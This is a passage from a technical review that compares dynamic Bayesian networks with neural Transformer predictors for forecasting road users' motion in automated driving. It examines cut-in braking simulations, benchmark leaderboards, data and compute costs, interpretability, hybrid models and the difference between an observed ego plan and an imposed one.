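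Katrakazas and colleagues report that road information improved the model by up to 9% in collision-prone traffic. This figure is the increase in the calculated probability that a vehicle is dangerous, which does not mean that the model was right more often. The probability also rose by up to 14% when no vehicle was dangerous. When the classifier rated the traffic as safe, the road information lowered this probability by up to 8% for vehicles that were dangerous.

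The real driving data came from one trip on the M1, and the analysis covered the 48 seconds with the most alarming TTC values. A vehicle counted as dangerous if its TTC was below 1.5 seconds. The formula also uses TTC, so the test cannot show whether the warnings were correct. Road information could still be useful as a fallback. If the sensors fail or a lorry blocks their view, the ego vehicle could slow down in response to information that the traffic ahead is unstable.

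### Braking for a car that cuts in

Talluri and colleagues use their network of 15 slices at 10 Hz to decide when the ego vehicle should brake for a car that moves into its lane. The network evaluates three hypotheses:

- Lateral evidence: the other car is moving into the ego vehicle's lane.
- Lateral safety: there is still space between the sides of the two vehicles.
- Longitudinal safety: the TTC is above two seconds.

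Lateral evidence is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for sideways speed and one for sideways distance. If the distance is zero and the car is moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the formula gives a probability of 0.65. If the distance is half a metre, the probability is at most 0.08 in any one time slice, however fast the car is moving sideways. The other two hypotheses are yes-or-no rules that Talluri and colleagues took from an existing model of a careful human driver, so their main addition is the evidence that a cut-in has begun.

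The network was tested in a simulator from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which already contained four other models. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, a 2024 study, explains how they work. Reg157, named after the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, brakes at 6 metres per second squared when the TTC falls below a threshold that depends on speed. The same regulation defines the second model, the careful human driver. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) brakes when the distances ahead and to the side are both too short. The Fuzzy Safety Model can also brake gently, before the situation becomes critical.

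The table gives the share of simulated cut-ins that ended in a crash. Low speed means the ego vehicle was travelling at 10 to 60 kilometres per hour, and high speed means 70 to 130.

| Model | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 6.81% | 9.22% |
| RSS | 5.52% | 10.62% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 5.66% | 11.75% |
| Reg157 | 14.14% | 20.43% |
| Careful human driver | 23.40% | 25.30% |

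The network had the fewest crashes at high speed and came third at low speed. Its lead over RSS is small, but it had far fewer crashes than the human-driver model it builds on. In one example, a car travelling at 10 kilometres per hour cuts in 41 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 90. The network starts braking after 0.5 seconds, while RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model start after 1.3. In those 0.8 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 18 metres. Talluri and colleagues chose this example because only their network avoided the crash.

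### Do the published figures agree?

A separate table in the same paper lists how often the network avoided a crash at four of the high speeds.

| Ego vehicle's speed | Crashes avoided, human-driver model | Crashes avoided, network | Minimum TTC, human-driver model | Minimum TTC, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h | 80.0% | 95.4% | 3.00 s | 1.00 s |
| 90 km/h | 79.5% | 94.5% | 2.80 s | 0.87 s |
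| 110 km/h | 78.0% | 96.7% | 2.00 s | 0.96 s |
| 130 km/h | 77.0% | 96.0% | 1.10 s | 0.58 s |

The avoidance rates imply a crash rate of about 4.4% for the network, less than half the 9.22% in the overall results. The table omits 80, 100 and 120 kilometres per hour, but for those speeds to explain the gap, their crash rate would have to average nearly 16%, compared with 3% to 6% at the speeds on either side. The two tables probably cover different sets of cut-ins, but the paper does not explain the difference. The network performs better than the human-driver model in both.

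The TTC columns are harder to explain. Talluri and colleagues list the difference at 70 kilometres per hour as an improvement of two seconds, but the network's value is lower, meaning the vehicles came closer to colliding. The network may have turned some crashes into near misses, which would have lowered its average, but this cannot account for the whole difference. Even if the averages exclude crashes and the additional near misses all had a TTC of zero, the network's average at 70 kilometres per hour would still be about 2.5 seconds if nothing else changed.

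The columns may have been swapped, but the paper's results for extreme cases don't show whether they were. With the ego vehicle at 90 kilometres per hour and the other car at 10, the network's average TTC is 2.08 seconds, higher than the human-driver model's 1.50. At 130 kilometres per hour, the network's average TTC is the lowest of all five models. Until somebody resolves this, the TTC figures are not evidence that the network keeps a larger safety margin.

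### What a simulated crash rate measures

Simulation lets engineers repeat crashes that would be too dangerous to stage, and compare models fairly by testing them all on the same crashes. It can also show where a method is weak, as it did with left turns across oncoming traffic. Public code makes fair comparison easier. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025), for example, uses the public code for the regulation to compare another braking model with the same four alternatives.

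The crash rate depends on which cases the engineers choose. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 130 kilometres per hour and a car cuts in at 10, the gap shrinks by 73 metres before their speeds match, even with immediate braking at the simulator's limit of 7.6 metres per second squared. If the car cuts in closer than that, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. Every model's crash rate rises with more such cases and falls with more gentle cut-ins. A rate of 9.22% therefore does not show how often a car using the network would crash on a real motorway, where most cut-ins are harmless.

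The choice of cases can also favour one model over another. The 2024 study of scenario parameters used the same four rival models to show that the effect of this choice depends on the system under test. Talluri and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curves to a cut-in from the same simulator they later used to test the network, which may have given the network an advantage. Their two safety rules also used exact positions and speeds from the simulator, which a car's sensors would not provide.

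The crash rates do not measure needless braking. Every test contained a cut-in, so a model that braked whenever a neighbouring car drifted slightly would have scored well. On a real road, such a model would often brake for drivers who stay in their lane, and a car close behind could run into the ego vehicle. Engineers can safely measure this by running the network on long recordings of ordinary traffic and counting how often it would have braked needlessly. Neither the junction tests of Lefèvre and colleagues nor the cut-in tests include such a count.

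## How do dynamic Bayesian networks compare with neural predictors?

Most current trajectory predictors are neural networks, and the leading ones are Transformers. An engineer who builds a dynamic Bayesian network chooses the variables and draws the arrows between them. A neural predictor has millions of parameters instead of such a diagram, and training adjusts them so that the forecasts fit recorded traffic.

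Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, describe the usual design, which has an encoder and a decoder:

1. The software supplies the past positions, headings and speeds of all the road users, and a map divided into short lines.
2. The encoder converts each track and each piece of the map into a list of numbers.
3. It repeatedly updates each road user's list with a weighted average of the lists for other road users and nearby lanes. This operation is called attention.
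4. The decoder converts the results into several possible trajectories, usually six, each with a score.

The network computes the weights in step 3 from the lists, so engineers don't have to specify that the car in front matters more than the car behind. If two neighbouring cars get attention scores of 2 and 0, for example, their weights are e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12.

Each recording shows only one of the futures that could have followed. Training therefore usually corrects only the predicted trajectory closest to what happened, so the others can represent different manoeuvres. However, several of them often end up nearly identical. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by making each trajectory depend on the ones before it.

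### Who leads the public benchmarks?

Argoverse 2 is a collection of about 250,000 traffic scenes from six American cities. A predictor gets five seconds of each scene and forecasts the next six seconds. In *MoCAR*, Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026) compared their predictor of the same name with 11 others on the test scenes in October 2026. These are four of the results, with errors in metres.

| Predictor | Final error, closest of six | Final error, highest-scored trajectory | Misses | Closest of six, with probability penalty |
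|---|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT | 1.16 | 4.06 | 14% | 1.79 |
| MoCAR | 1.17 | 4.08 | 13% | 1.83 |
| DeMo | 1.17 | 3.74 | 13% | 1.84 |
| QCNet | 1.29 | 4.30 | 16% | 1.91 |

A miss means that none of the six trajectories ends within two metres of the true position. The good results in the first column are for the closest of the six trajectories, which an ego vehicle cannot identify in advance. If it relies on the trajectory with the highest score, the error after six seconds is about four metres.

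The penalty in the last column is (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the closest trajectory. For DONUT it averages 0.63. Giving all six trajectories the same probability would give a penalty of 0.69, so DONUT's probabilities are only slightly better than equal ones. One likely reason is that several trajectories follow the same manoeuvre and share its probability. A planner that needs the probability of a left turn would have to add up the probabilities of all the trajectories that turn left.

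The comparison covers only single models, but the public leaderboard also accepts combinations of models. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) listed DeMo sixth and QCNet thirteenth in November 2026. Argoverse 2 has a separate benchmark for predicting several road users together, on which *IMR* (2026) reports a score 0.06 better than QCNeXt's, the previous best.

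The other major benchmarks come from the driverless-car company Waymo. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, July 2026) reported the best results on every measure of Waymo's motion prediction benchmark, using a retrained version of DONUT. The original version had done very badly on Waymo's main score because its training concentrated on getting one trajectory very close to the truth, while the score favours trajectories that spread over many possible outcomes. A predictor's rank therefore depends partly on which measure its designers trained it for.

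Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page describes the harder task of forecasting two interacting road users together for eight seconds from one second of history. The 2025 winner, Parallel ModeSeq by Zhou and colleagues, missed in 38% of cases, compared with 78% for Waymo's simple recurrent baseline. Waymo is holding no formal contests in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

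None of the 12 predictors that Xu and colleagues compare or the 11 interaction entries that Zhou and colleagues list is a dynamic Bayesian network. The full leaderboards are much longer, so someone may have entered one. The format allows it, since the junction network of Schulz and colleagues already produces weighted sets of joint trajectories.

No common test has compared the two approaches on varied city traffic, so the difference between their errors in metres is unknown. Neural predictors have performed well on tens of thousands of test scenes, while many of the Bayesian studies used fewer than a hundred. On the narrower task of recognising motorway lane changes, the simple filter of Kılınç and colleagues was about as accurate as a Transformer, or better.

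### How much data does each need?

*HiMAP* (2026) reports training its neural predictor on the 199,908 scenes in the Argoverse 2 training set, which last 11 seconds each, or about 611 hours in total. Training took 64 passes through these scenes on eight graphics processors. Kooij and colleagues trained and tested their dynamic Bayesian network for pedestrians on about seven minutes of recordings, and Lefèvre and colleagues set the key probabilities of their junction network by hand.

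The difference matters more in rare situations or new places than in ordinary traffic, for which large public datasets already exist. Xu and colleagues tested four predictors on Argoverse 1, an older dataset, without retraining them. After three seconds, DeMo's closest predicted trajectory was off by 2.03 metres and MoCAR's by 1.24. DeMo's error on Argoverse 2 was 1.17 metres, even after six seconds. Unfamiliar traffic is not the only possible cause of DeMo's larger error on Argoverse 1, because that dataset gives only two seconds of history and leaves out speed and heading, which Xu and colleagues had to calculate from positions.

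A model based on traffic rules might transfer better to new cities, because a give-way line means the same thing in each of them. However, the gaps that drivers accept vary between places, and studies of dynamic Bayesian networks rarely tested a network in a new place without adjusting it.

### Computing time as road users are added

Doubling the number of road users roughly quadruples the computation a neural predictor needs for attention between them, whereas the joint table of a dynamic Bayesian network grows exponentially with the number of road users. Xu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds per scene for QCNet, 67 for MoCAR and 127 for DONUT on a single high-end graphics card. The method of Schulz and colleagues took about 300 milliseconds for only three vehicles, though it ran on an ordinary processor with unoptimised code.

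Part of this advantage comes from not considering combinations of vehicles' futures. Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications*, found that many predictors saved computation by ignoring how vehicles' future behaviours depend on one another. Predictors that enumerate joint futures face the same growth in combinations as a Bayesian network. *M2I* (2022) gives the example of two vehicles with a few hundred possible destinations each. With 300 each, there are 90,000 pairs.

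Newer joint predictors avoid enumerating every combination of routes by generating only a few complete scenes. If six vehicles have three routes each, six scenes can cover at most six of the 729 combinations. This works well if the scenes include the likely combinations, but the rest get no probability. A particle filter with too few particles has the same weakness.

### Noisy and missing inputs

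A dynamic Bayesian network can sum over the possible values of a missing measurement, which is one of its main theoretical attractions. In tests by Kılınç and colleagues, however, this did no better than giving boosted trees the last known value. Neural predictors can also cope with gaps, for example by leaving missing time steps out of the attention calculation, as Xu and colleagues did with the shorter histories in Argoverse 1.

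A vehicle that the sensors have never detected is a harder problem. Mozaffari and colleagues criticised most of the predictors they reviewed for assuming that the ego vehicle can observe all relevant traffic. A Bayesian network does not solve this either, unless its designer includes a variable for a possible hidden vehicle.

Measurement errors can harm predictions more than benchmarks suggest, because researchers carefully clean the recordings before publishing them. Salehi and colleagues added realistic errors to Argoverse 2 and tested five Transformer predictors on it. The predictors tolerated ordinary sensor noise fairly well but did much worse with positions that other vehicles reported by radio, because a vehicle that misjudges its own location passes that error on. In the worst case, prediction errors grew sixfold.

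Cleaning the inputs with a Kalman filter still left errors up to four times as large as normal. Retraining on noisy data kept the increase below a factor of 1.5, even when there was more noise than in the training data. In a Bayesian network, an engineer could instead widen the bell curve for the reported position, without collecting new data. But the network would still count a persistent location error many times.

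### Can an engineer see why a forecast is wrong?

Engineers can inspect the variables of a dynamic Bayesian network directly. If Lefèvre and colleagues' junction network gives a false alarm, engineers can check whether it wrongly estimated the gap, the driver's route or the driver's intention to stop, and then correct the probability table that caused the error.

A missing arrow is much harder to find. Suppose a network recognises a right turn from two clues, slowing down and a flashing indicator, and treats them as independent once the manoeuvre is known. These invented figures describe the drivers at one junction.

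| Drivers | Share of all drivers | Slow down | Indicate | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning right | 30% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Going straight on | 70% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

For drivers turning right, independence holds, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Among those going straight on, most who slow down also indicate, perhaps because they are about to park just beyond the junction. The network has no arrow between the two clues, so it expects only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of these drivers to do both. When it observes both clues, it calculates the probability of a right turn as

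(0.3 × 0.72) / (0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97

With the true figure of 8%, the answer is 0.79. Every number in the network's tables is correct, so an engineer who checks each one against the recordings will find nothing wrong. Finding the error requires checking how often the clues occur together, or how often predictions given a 97% probability come true. A network with 14 variables, like the one Li and colleagues built for motorways, has 91 pairs to check, and some dependencies involve three or more variables.

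Dynamic Bayesian networks are therefore easy to read, but they may still be hard to debug. They become harder to read when engineers replace probability tables with learned components, such as Gindele's random forests.

Neural predictors are becoming easier to inspect. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that gives every relevant vehicle in the scene an explicit probability of keeping lane, moving left or moving right. The network treats vehicles as nodes in a graph and passes information along the links between them. The intention probabilities then guide each vehicle's predicted trajectory, and training penalises predicted futures that are incompatible with one another.

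On the NGSIM recordings, the predicted intentions were correct in 90.1% of cases on I-80 and 91.0% on US-101. The trajectory error (RMSE) was up to 53% lower than with the strongest competing model, and fewer of the predicted trajectories collided. An intention label makes the forecast easier to understand but does not show which evidence led to it. A Bayesian network's probability tables show how much each observation changed the odds, although the network's independence assumptions can make that amount wrong.

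Researchers can also examine a neural network's internal numbers. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests on three neural driving models. The researchers read off each model's internal prediction of another vehicle's path, altered it, and checked whether the ego vehicle's plan changed. The plan changed in 113 of 181 cases. In the other 68, an engineer might have been wrong to blame a bad plan on the prediction.

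The predictor in *Recall to Predict* (2026) builds its forecasts from a bank of example motions that people can inspect. Its closest trajectory on Argoverse 2 was off by 1.33 metres, close behind the leading predictors, but it did less well on measures that account for its confidence.

Neural predictors can also learn uncertainty. Knoche and colleagues argue that training should aim for an accurate probability distribution over all future positions, from which software can select the six trajectories that suit a particular benchmark or planner. But the benchmarks give little incentive to make the probabilities correct. Waymo's main score uses only the order of the confidence values, so 0.9 and 0.6 count the same as 0.09 and 0.06. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their scores for ranking, not calibration. Calibration is therefore an open question for many neural predictors,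 as it is for most of the Bayesian networks.

### Intentions from a Bayesian network, motion from a neural one

Engineers can also combine the two methods. In Hao and colleagues' lane-change predictor, a dynamic Bayesian network supplies intention probabilities to a Transformer. In *Learning-enabled multi-modal motion prediction in urban environments*, Trentin, Ma and colleagues (2023) used the learned part for a narrower task, predicting how hard each driver will accelerate or brake.

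The Bayesian network follows the design that Lefèvre and colleagues used for junctions. A particle filter estimates how likely the vehicle is to take each route and to stop at the junction, and a Markov chain then predicts its position and speed along each route.

In the original version, hand-written rules determined how likely each acceleration was. To account for another vehicle, the software had to multiply by a large table of collision probabilities at every step. Trentin and colleagues replaced these rules with a small neural network. Its inputs cover the past four seconds and include the driver's acceleration, the bends ahead, the car in front and the two vehicles that matter most at the next junction. The network predicts an acceleration profile for the next four seconds, which the software converts into ten bell curves, one for every 0.4 seconds.

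They compared the two versions on four recorded scenes with between 6 and 18 vehicles each. The errors are final displacement errors.

| Scene | Time per forecast, rules | Time per forecast, learned | Error, rules | Error, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with a priority road | 3.83 s | 0.97 s | 3.22 m | 2.75 m |
| Junction without a priority road | 5.96 s | 1.14 s | 4.83 m | 4.49 m |
| T-junction | 5.60 s | 0.80 s | 3.73 m | 3.75 m |
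| Roundabout | 3.18 s | 1.22 s | 5.23 m | 3.75 m |

The learned version was three to seven times as fast and more accurate in three of the four scenes. It was still too slow for a vehicle that updates its forecasts ten times a second. Some test scenes came from the inD dataset, which also supplied training data, so the neural network may have been trained on some of the same traffic.

The test also barely evaluates the Bayesian part of the system, because Trentin and colleagues counted only the error on the route that turned out best, regardless of the probabilities the network gave to the routes. These errors also cannot be compared with those from Argoverse 2, which has a longer prediction horizon and a different way of choosing the trajectory to score.

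*Short-Term Traffic Participants Behaviour Prediction for Automated Vehicles*, Zamani Abnili's thesis at the University of Waterloo, combines a dynamic Bayesian network with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The combined model predicts the speeds of nearby vehicles and whether a driver on the motorway will yield to one joining from a slip road. The Bayesian network produces stepped values, so a Kalman filter smooths the result.

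On recordings from US-101, the model's average speed error was below 1.6 miles per hour, and the correlation between predicted and actual speed was above 0.95. A high correlation is unsurprising because a car's speed changes little from one moment to the next. The model also did better than two standard recurrent networks, which is stronger evidence that the Bayesian part helped. The junction and roundabout results came from simulated traffic, and the pandemic prevented a planned test on small-scale vehicles.

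Rules can also correct a neural predictor's forecasts. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) uses a logic program to rescore the six trajectories from an existing predictor. For one predictor on Argoverse 2, this reduced errors by 0.1% to 0.3% overall and by up to 1.6% for buses. These small gains suggest that the neural network had already learned most of what the rules contained, at least for common traffic.

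### Why observing a plan differs from imposing it

An ego vehicle choosing between plans needs to know how other drivers would respond to each one. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Waymo, 2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues proposed a neural network that takes a future trajectory for the ego vehicle as an extra input when predicting the other drivers' trajectories. They trained it on recordings, in which the ego vehicle's future trajectory is already known.

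This can make the forecast dangerously optimistic. Suppose that 30% of drivers on a roundabout are willing to let a waiting car in. Human drivers who are waiting notice this, and they enter in 90% of the cases where the other driver is making room but in only 2% of the others. Among the recordings in which the waiting car entered, the share of drivers who yielded is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.95

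A model trained on these recordings can correctly learn that 95% of drivers yield when a car enters. But an ego vehicle that enters without checking meets the ordinary mix of drivers, of whom only 30% are willing to make room. Some of the others will brake once they see it coming, though perhaps too late. The 95% figure doesn't carry over because a car's entry in the recordings was evidence that the other driver would make room, while the ego vehicle's entry reflects only its own plan.

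Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, expressed the difference with two Bayesian networks. In the network for recorded traffic, arrows run from each car's state to the other car's next state. When the ego vehicle follows a fixed plan, the arrows into its own states disappear, because it no longer responds to anybody. The two forecasts are

observed: P(other car's trajectory | starting states, ego trajectory)

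imposed: P(other car's trajectory | starting states, do(ego trajectory))

where "do" means that someone has set the ego trajectory from outside.

Tang and colleagues demonstrated the danger in a simulation of two cars approaching the same point, each 15 metres away. The human driver was travelling at 8 metres per second and the ego vehicle at 5, so the human would normally go first. The ego vehicle planned to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared to 10 metres per second. If the human kept a steady speed, the two cars would arrive about 0.1 seconds apart.

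Given the plan as an observation, the model predicted that the human driver would always yield and the cars would never collide, because in the recorded-traffic network a driver was unlikely to accelerate so hard unless the other car was giving way. When Tang and colleagues imposed the plan and simulated what happened next, the human driver sometimes did not yield, and otherwise began braking much later than the model had predicted.

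They then examined Trajectron++, a recurrent neural predictor that can take the ego vehicle's plan as an input. They tested it on nuScenes, which *SHARP* (2026) describes as 50,000 scenarios with six-second forecasts. They divided each plan into three two-second parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The two later parts accounted for nearly 40% of the improvement in average displacement error, although they should not have helped at all, because other drivers cannot react to something that has not happened yet.

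Removing the connection that passed the whole plan to the network at once reduced this leak to almost zero. The average displacement error stayed at 1.61 metres, but the score for the predicted probabilities became worse, so the faulty version would have scored better on an ordinary benchmark. The leak improved the error by only about a centimetre on average, perhaps because most recorded scenes contain little interaction, but a planner relies on these forecasts precisely when drivers do interact.

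A dynamic Bayesian network can produce either forecast. An engineer gets the observed version by entering the ego vehicle's future plan as evidence and smoothing over all the time slices. The engineer gets the imposed version by fixing the ego vehicle's position in each slice, ignoring the arrows into it and running the rest of the network forward, so that the simulated drivers respond only to what the ego vehicle has already done.

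Neural predictors that generate motion step by step can also be adapted to a given ego plan. The planner in *INTERACT* (2026) does this with a predictor called SMART, without retraining it. The predictions respect the order of events if each step of the other vehicles' motion is predicted using only the steps of the plan that have already happened.

Even a correct intervention can give a poor forecast if the recordings contain nothing like the plan. For example, human drivers seldom force their way into a roundabout, so a model has few examples of how others respond. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate check for unfamiliar plans, so that the planner does not choose a plan merely because the predictor is wrong about it.

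### What do companies say about their prediction systems?

In their survey, Abdel Madjid and colleagues summarise what several companies had disclosed by 2025. Tesla uses a neural network that forecasts trajectories from camera images and learns from data collected by its cars. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, detects road users and predicts their motion in one step, and combines learned methods with constraints from the traffic rules. Waymo keeps perception, prediction and planning as separate modules. Its researchers publish neural predictors such as MultiPath++, but Abdel Madjid and colleagues found it difficult to establish which algorithms its vehicles run.

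Baidu's Apollo platform is easier to examine because its code is public. It has separate predictors for road users who stay in one lane, those who may change lane and those who do not follow lanes. Later versions added a map-based model for pedestrians and one for interactions between vehicles.

None of these accounts documents the use of a dynamic Bayesian network. A company could still use one without saying so, for example to check the forecasts of a neural predictor. Documented industrial work on Bayesian networks comes mostly from carmakers. BMW researchers helped develop the junction network of Schulz and colleagues, and Daimler's engineers shrank their static lane-change network to fit a production car's control unit. Neither project shows that such a network has been used in a car carrying passengers without a human at the wheel.
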